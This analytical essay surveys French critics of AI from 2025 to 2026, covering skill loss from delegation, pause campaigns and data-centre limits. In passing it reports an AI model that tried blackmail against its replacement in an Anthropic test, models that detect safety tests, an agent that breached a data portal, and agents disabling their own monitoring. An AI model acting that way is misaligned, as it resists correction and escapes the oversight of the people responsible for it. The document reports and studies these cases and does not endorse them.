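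Music streaming already has the flood of cheap machine-made work that she worries will drown everything else. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), the streaming service Deezer reported that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of what it streams. Deezer labels them and leaves them out of its recommendations, which a less careful company might not do.

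### A solved problem and an understood one

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, September 2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, make a complaint that resembles Alombert's. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they argue that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

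These mathematicians do not belong to the tradition of Ellul, and they do not say that the machines fail. Their title applies a word from AI safety to the companies, which pursue a measurable substitute for what mathematicians want. For example, the model's 3SUM proof already refuted the hypothesis, but Alman and Vassilevska Williams made it easier for other people to learn from by simplifying it.

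The disagreement is about value. Someone who only wants to know whether a statement is true loses nothing when a machine proves it, and a patient waiting for a drug may not care whether any chemist understands how the machine found it. But mathematicians usually come to understand a subject by struggling with its problems, so if machines solve the problems first, people may lose the skill as well as the understanding.

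### Whether delegation destroys skill

Sadin worries most about the young. He told Agüero (2026), in *Èric Sadin, filósofo*, that children will ask why they should go to school if AI does all their work. Fernández Irusta (2026), in *Éric Sadin*, reports his anger at adults who "abandon" their children to generative AI.

Alombert relies on a study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions. In a final session, nine of its members wrote unaided, and their connections were still weaker than those of people who had practised without help. In 2025 Alombert wrote that using ChatGPT causes "cerebral atrophy". The study does not show atrophy, because the researchers measured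 electrical activity during a task, not loss of brain tissue. In the discussion of June 2026 she conceded that the study might not be representative.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at work in four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system to point out adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies. In the three months before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients. In the three months after, they still did some colonoscopies without AI, and found at least one adenoma in 22.4 per cent of those patients, a fall of about a fifth.

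The study was observational, so something else may have changed. The clinics carried out 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more tired or seen different patients. Even with the system switched on, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower share than they had found before without it. Yet when Cesare Hassan and colleagues (2023) combined 21 randomised trials with about 18,000 patients, doctors had found adenomas in 44 per cent of patients when they used AI and 36 per cent when they did not. The Polish result is a warning about what happens when the system is off, and other researchers need to repeat it.

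Experiments on learning give firmer evidence. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students help with mathematics exercises. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than those with only their books, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without it. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did 127 per cent better in practice than those with only their books, and about as well in the exam. In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published an experiment in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50 per cent on a test afterwards, against 67 per cent for those without, and were not significantly faster. Within the AI group, people who had asked for explanations scored much better than people who had let the assistant write the code, though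 those who asked may already have been keener to learn.

People can also improve by learning from a machine that is better than they are. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, and found that after AlphaGo's victory the players made better moves and tried new ones more often. They could study the machine's games, but had to play their own without its help. Verdier describes something similar in France, where many students load a course into a model and have it coach them for the exam. He also mentions that French naval officers begin their training on a sailing ship.

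Delegation can therefore weaken skill, and the harm is clearest in people who are still learning. But the Turkish students who received hints and the Go players showed no measurable loss. This supports Alombert, who holds that the design matters, more than Sadin, who holds that the loss is inevitable.

### An AI that does what each user wants

If a student asks an AI system for a finished essay and it writes one well and honestly, it has done what she wanted. Over a few years, though, such help could cause the loss of faculties that Sadin fears. Alignment researchers know about part of this problem. In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel, of DeepMind, distinguished between aligning an AI system with a person's instructions, with what the person would want if better informed, and with the person's interests. Writing the essay follows the student's instructions but may go against her interests.

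Some companies have tried to act on the distinction. Anthropic uses its own document to align its models, although Verdier says it wants to align them with the Constitution of the United States. Under the version of that document Anthropic published in January 2026, its model Claude should accept reliance that a user would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve should get a different kind of help.

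The user's approval is a poor guide to which case is which. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2026), several of them at Anthropic, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a severe risk of distorting the user's picture of reality in about one in 1,300. Users tended to rate conversations that could undermine their judgement more favourably than others, so a company that trains a model on their ratings may make the problem worse. Alombert and colleagues discuss a related danger, that a chatbot mostly returns our own opinions. Alombert thinks we change through friction with other people, who disagree with us and don't always want to listen.

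Alombert warns that talk of alignment can distract from social and political questions. Even if a chatbot conforms perfectly to its maker's moral values, she does not find it moral to give it to teenagers who don't understand how it works, when it says "I" to them and is designed to hold their attention. She would first ask whether anyone should offer teenagers such a chatbot at all. Drug companies must study side effects before selling a product widely, and she wonders why digital companies don't have to do the same.

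A system that served each user's considered interests could still leave users worse off as a group. Each writer in Doshi and Hauser's experiment had good reason to accept the AI's ideas, and none could have preserved the variety of the whole collection by refusing them. Alignment researchers usually evaluate one conversation at a time, so they miss this loss. They also overlook the loss of skill, which matters because people can oversee AI systems only if they can tell when the systems are wrong. In Dratsch's experiment, the least experienced radiologists were the worst at spotting the AI's errors.

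A hospital could protect its doctors' skill by having them do one colonoscopy in five without AI. If the trials are right, the doctors would miss some growths this year that the AI would have found. No patient would volunteer to be examined without AI, and an AI system that did what each patient wanted would never suggest it.

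## 2025 to 2026: pause, refusal or democratic control

In February 2025, when President Macron hosted an international AI summit in Paris, French critics gave several incompatible answers to the questions of who could limit AI for a whole country or the world, and what the limit should cover. These questions are easier to answer within a single institution. A hospital, for example, can order its doctors to do part of their work without AI.

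### The summit and its opponents

At the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024, AI companies had promised to publish safety plans in time for Paris. According to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, an article from the British defence institute RUSI, the French organisers made no room in the programme to check whether they had. Investment got more attention. Regnauld points out in *La sommation technologique* that the 109 billion euros Macron announced came mostly from private investors and would pay for data centres. He thinks the clash between Macron and the American vice-president, who attacked Europe's digital rules, hid their agreement that everything should become digital.

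The Hiatus coalition formed to resist the mass deployment of AI. The signatories of its *L'IA contre les droits humains, sociaux et environnementaux* (2025) include the leaders of the Human Rights League, a magistrates' union, a teachers' union and L'Atelier Paysan, a cooperative that helps farmers build their own tools. They direct their demands at French and European policymakers, whom they accuse of serving the technology industry. The English text, La Quadrature du Net's *Launch of the Hiatus Coalition, to Resist AI and its World* (2025), calls for "democratic control over this technology and a drastic limitation of its uses".

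The signatories argue from harms that have already begun. Data centres consume water and electricity, companies exploit the workers in poorer countries who maintain the systems, and governments bring AI into public services while cutting their budgets. The signatories see the European Union's AI Act as a way of promoting the market, and they think Europe has probably lost the race with the United States and China. They never mention superintelligence or extinction, and they don't say which use should end first or which institution should decide. In *Faut-il critiquer l'IA ?*, Bortzmeyer (2025), a sympathetic engineer, objected that they had missed their target by giving AI too large a role.

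PauseAI, a movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, was concerned about superintelligence. Its French association is called Pause IA. PauseAI called for a global treaty in *Make AI Safety the Focus at the Paris AI Action Summit*, a petition to the organisers and national delegations. Under the treaty, governments would stop the development of potentially dangerous general systems until people knew how to build them safely and govern them for everyone's benefit. Pause IA also planned a public event for more than 200 people to prepare proposals for the summit.

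On 10 February 2025, Éric Sadin and the national journalists' union held a counter-summit at a theatre near the official summit at the Grand Palais. Teachers, journalists, civil servants and artists were due to describe what AI was doing to their work. Nineteen organisations of artists and authors, from literary translators to sculptors, backed the event in Intersyndicale artistes-auteur·ices' *Nous soutenons le contre-sommet de l’IA* (2025). They objected to the plundering of their works, insecure jobs and the impoverishment of culture. Sadin later told Libération that the day drew a crowd but that the momentum soon faded. He therefore ended *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* with seven demands and seven types of action. In October 2025 he thought people had two or three years left before it was too late.

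France could do much of what Hiatus and the counter-summit wanted on its own, since it runs its own schools and benefit offices. It could not stop American and Chinese companies from building a superintelligence, so the summit mattered to PauseAI mainly because other governments had sent delegations.

### Maxime Fournes and Le Mouton numérique

Early in 2026 Gresea interviewed two of these opponents. Maxime Fournes had researched deep learning, the method behind today's AI models. He took a year off to think about where the work was leading, then joined PauseAI and became its president in December 2025. He calls his position neither anti-tech nor techno-optimist. Le Mouton numérique ("the digital sheep") is a feminist, anti-racist and anti-capitalist collective whose president signed the Hiatus manifesto. It has campaigned against the algorithm that the French family benefits office, the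 CAF, uses to choose which claimants to inspect.

| | Maxime Fournes | Le Mouton numérique |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | Nobody understands or can reliably control systems that approach human ability in every field, and they could kill almost everyone | AI reinforces existing domination, for instance by class and sex, and makes people depend on systems they did not choose |
| Capitalism | A handful of companies driven by profit and competition are making a choice that belongs to society | AI is the latest form of technological capitalism, and similar techniques will appear as long as the same people hold power |
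| What should stop | The race to artificial general intelligence; existing systems and specialised AI may continue | Whatever people do not need, which they have to judge from particular situations |
| Who should act | The United States and China, by treaty, and governments that license large training runs | Unions, benefit claimants, social movements and a left-wing government |

Fournes states that AI safety researchers put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 30 per cent on average, but people who expect a disaster are more likely than others to enter that field. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023, and the median estimate was 5 per cent for human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Fournes's conclusion doesn't depend on the higher figure, since he argues that even a tenth of it would justify an unprecedented effort.

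He has a good reply to people who want governments to deal with present harms first. He estimates that experts need about six months to analyse a risk and governments another year or two to regulate it, by which time companies have replaced the models. His own interview went out of date quickly. In it he said that AI could carry out two-hour tasks by itself, and by November METR was reporting tasks more than ten times as long.

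Le Mouton numérique thinks the campaign against the CAF has shown people the dangers of AI more concretely than science fiction's distant dystopias have. But its members fear that if they win in court and the CAF drops its algorithm, human officials will carry out just as many inspections and freeze just as many families' incomes, and journalists will lose interest. They therefore suspect that critics of technology, themselves included, start from what educated people find interesting, such as statistical models and European regulations, instead of what makes claimants' lives impossible.

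This is convincing about the CAF, where officials could do the same harm with a list of random names. It is less convincing about the OpenAI agent that breached a data portal in Australia. The breach served nobody's interest, so asking who dominates whom does not explain it. The collective accepts that machines have effects of their own, but says these effects depend on how much room people have to negotiate before a technical choice becomes fixed. It therefore rejects Ellul's view that technique is autonomous, which it thinks rules out democratic control from the start.

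Neither Fournes nor the collective wants to abolish all AI. Fournes would keep specialised systems because they offer more benefit for less risk. The collective thinks people who reject all AI often forget those who rely on a device because nobody has made a building or service accessible to them. It adds that a general refusal would ignore data labellers in poorer countries who are fighting for better wages. Fournes also wants the public to be able to inspect every algorithm that scores people, so the two agree about systems like the CAF's, though neither says so.

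In the same issue, the Brussels computer scientist Hugues Bersini, whose institute develops AI for public services, says he shares the alarm of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He imagines a system that diverts a hospital's electricity to increase its own output. Evidently, someone can want publicly controlled AI and still fear that people will lose control of it.

### Regnauld against refusal

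Irénée Regnauld, who helped found Le Mouton numérique and now studies how software developers relate to AI, published his book in September 2026. In *Dépasser les binarismes de la tech*, Guillaud (2026) welcomed it as a way out of the choice between merging with the machines and burning everything.

Regnauld thinks critics who say that AI does not work are already irrelevant, because people have made AI part of their lives. The French are among the most active users of generative AI in the world. He expects these habits to survive even if the financial bubble bursts. He cites the researcher Henrik Skaug Sætra, who argues that critics who dismissed language models as "stochastic parrots", machines that recombine words without understanding them, were slow to see the models' effects on society.

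This is also part of his case against a complete break with industrial modernity. People can't just give up technologies they need every day, and he thinks total refusal is often powerless. He also worries that nostalgia for an older world could give reactionaries an opportunity. He instead proposes democratic control over how technology is designed. Unions would negotiate over AI at work, and public services and local councils would discuss which uses people need. People would have a right not to digitise an activity, or to undo its digitisation. Society would own the infrastructure that it could not safely leave to the market or to an authoritarian state.

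Supporters of refusal doubt that anyone can take technology over in this way. In *Torpiller les dépendances technologiques, inventer de nouvelles techniques*, the anonymous Comité invisible (2026) calls the idea of reappropriating technology to change its uses misleading. The ecological review Terrestres published this text in October 2026 and, two weeks later, *Qu’est-ce que la technocritique ?*, a critical reading of Regnauld by Allier and Lapière-Bourrély (2026).

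Cédric Mulet-Marquis, whose essay appeared with Pièces et main d'œuvre, refuses to discuss how good AI programs may become in five, ten or twenty years. He argues that a technical debate excludes ordinary people, because only experts can answer technical questions, and keeps anyone from asking whether to be for or against AI. He can consistently hold this position however capable new models become, but it gives him no way to judge whether a program is merely unpleasant or likely to kill people.

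Regnauld's own plan is limited by where AI systems are designed. He notes that French data centres mostly run systems imported from the United States. French unions and councils could decide whether to use such a system, but they would have little influence on its design.

### Who would pay for a pause

Regnauld complains that some moratorium campaigns treat a halt as the only solution and do not challenge the capitalist order behind AI. If he means that a pause would not make society fairer, he is right. The same people would own the companies afterwards, and workers would still label data for low wages. But PauseAI mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe, and governments have prevented serious damage before without changing the economic system. When they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, the chemical industry stayed in private hands.

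The complaint is more serious if it means that a pause would not last. A company that had borrowed 10 billion dollars at 6 per cent to build data centres for its next model would pay 50 million dollars in interest for every month of the pause. It could spend several million a month on lobbying and still save money if the pause ended a few weeks sooner. The makers of the old chemicals, such as DuPont, could sell substitutes. Fournes's proposal to redirect research towards specialised systems for medicine, science and education would give AI companies a similar option. But products such as software that reads X-rays may not earn enough to repay investors who funded a machine that could do almost any job.

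PauseAI's supporters have thought about part of this. In Pause IA's *La faisabilité d'une pause*, they accept that profit distorts some company directors' judgement, and that companies can capture a regulator by joining its discussions. They conclude that campaigners must prevent the pause from being lifted too early, and they count on politicians' fear of losing votes and on protests that damage a laboratory's reputation with its customers and staff. They may be too hopeful about voters, who would have to stay interested for years in a disaster that had not happened.

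Fournes gave a fuller answer when Gresea asked why he didn't campaign for public ownership or workers' control instead. He accepted democratic control over how companies deploy AI, but opposed publishing the most powerful models for anyone to download, which he compared to distributing the plans for a nuclear bomb. He said a pause should end only once researchers have solved alignment and societies have decided who controls such systems and how to share wealth if human work is no longer necessary. He wanted societies to make these decisions before anyone builds such a system, because afterwards its owners would be too strong.

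Fournes would deal with the economic order during the pause, whereas Regnauld wants to challenge it from the beginning. Fournes has the better case on timing, since changing who owns an industry can take decades. Public ownership would not remove the danger by itself either. The Soviet state owned its country's industry, and it still secretly broke the ban on biological weapons. But Regnauld has identified a problem that the campaign for a pause overlooks. Its supporters need to explain who would lose out from a pause and why those people would not end it.

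### A limit on data centres

Opposition to data centres is the most obvious cause on which these camps could cooperate. Regnauld reports that a group called Le nuage était sous nos pieds ("the cloud was under our feet") counted about fifteen local campaigns against them in December 2025. He also cites a forecast by the Shift Project, a French energy think tank, that European data centres will use between 165 and 200 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from about 97 in 2023. Some councils still give in, including Bordeaux's Green city government, which supported a huge new site.

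Suppose a company wants to build a 100-megawatt data centre outside a French town. Some residents worry about their water, a translators' union fears for its members' jobs, and a PauseAI volunteer fears superintelligence. They can all sign the same petition, much as Austrians with different motives voted together against the power station at Zwentendorf. But if they win, the company may build in Norway instead. That would protect the residents' water but do almost nothing to protect the translators' jobs or reduce the risk that worries the volunteer.

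Parliament could instead forbid any data centre larger than 100 megawatts. PauseAI would mainly care what a company could train at a site of that size. The AI Act already imposes extra duties on models that take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. Fournes overlooks this threshold when he describes the Act as based on uses rather than abilities, though he is right that companies may exceed it without permission. If each chip, with its share of the cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts and performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second, a 100-megawatt site can run about 71,000 chips, and a model trained on all of them would pass the threshold in about four days.

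To keep a 100-day training run below the threshold, Parliament would have to set the limit at about 4 megawatts. Few residents would object to a site that small, and a company could still get round the rule by linking several sites. Better training methods would weaken the rule further. If engineers halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a limit set at one eighth of the dangerous amount would last three years.

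Fournes therefore wants governments to license large training runs, and eventually to agree on this by treaty. That would suit PauseAI much better than a limit on data centres, but it would do less for Hiatus, because companies could still build data centres that only answer users' questions, and these also need water and electricity. Neither rule would affect the CAF, whose algorithm needs hardly any computing power.

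The allies would also disagree about when to lift a limit. If the company cooled its chips without water and ran them on spare nuclear electricity, some residents might withdraw their objection, but the volunteer would not. If researchers solved alignment and governments agreed on who should control the machines, PauseAI could accept a new training run that the translators would still oppose. People can support the same limit for different reasons, but they have to agree on its purpose to set its size and decide when it should end.

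They would also have to agree on methods. Fournes regards damage to property as violence, and PauseAI immediately expels members who joke about destroying a data centre. He adds that an attack would achieve nothing, because companies keep copies of their models around the world. Activists who want to "torpedo" technological dependence are unlikely to accept a ban on such jokes.

### French replies to the companies' doubts

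In 2026 the companies themselves began to discuss holding back. *Nouvelles sur l’IA de mars 2026* (2026), published on the French free-software site LinuxFr, observed that Anthropic's earlier safety policy would by then have forced the company to pause development unilaterally if it had still been following it. The example supports Regnauld's doubts about moratoriums, since Anthropic had dropped a promise when keeping it would have been expensive.

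After Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April, the review Le Grand Continent translated an interview with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who wants nobody to build a superintelligence. In the commentary in *L’IA est-elle en train de nous remplacer ?*, Storchan (2026) explains that safety tests can show that a model is at least as dangerous as it appeared, but cannot guarantee that it is no more dangerous. Unlike a car in a crash test, a model may detect the test and behave differently. The commentary does not discuss gnosis or the singularity.

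He is equally careful with alarming results. Anthropic had placed a model in a fictional company and given it information that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model tried blackmail in 96 per cent of the tests. Storchan stresses that the experimenters had deliberately left it few ethical options, and that nobody had seen such behaviour in real use. French critics in 2017 had rarely examined the evidence for the superintelligence argument in this much detail.

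On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published a text arguing that the world should be able to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI if the risks became too high. The Académie des technologies (2026), an official French advisory body, replied eight days later that slowing AI was not the main issue. It was more concerned about "toxic information", which spreads quickly online, exploits people's biases and makes them distrust one another. It recommended more critical thinking in schools, support for independent journalism and stricter rules for digital platforms.

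The Académie did not say why Anthropic's concern was mistaken, and better journalism would not stop an agent from disabling its own monitoring. But the Académie's members were right that a society needs shared facts to decide things together, and PauseAI depends on this too. Fournes hopes that citizens' assemblies and parliaments will use a pause to decide whether to build machines more intelligent than people, but they can hardly do so if they cannot agree on what current machines have done.

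By the autumn the argument had reached the French presidential campaign. In *Critiquer le technofascisme et la technocritique avec Irénée Régnauld* (Saliou, 2026), Regnauld described the opposing camps for listeners. In *« La technologie n’est pas intrinsèquement fasciste »*, an interview with Lefèvre (2026), he urged the left to take up the subject. The president elected in 2027 could refuse permission for data centres and keep AI out of benefit offices, but would need an agreement with Washington to affect a model that Anthropic or OpenAI kept for internal use.
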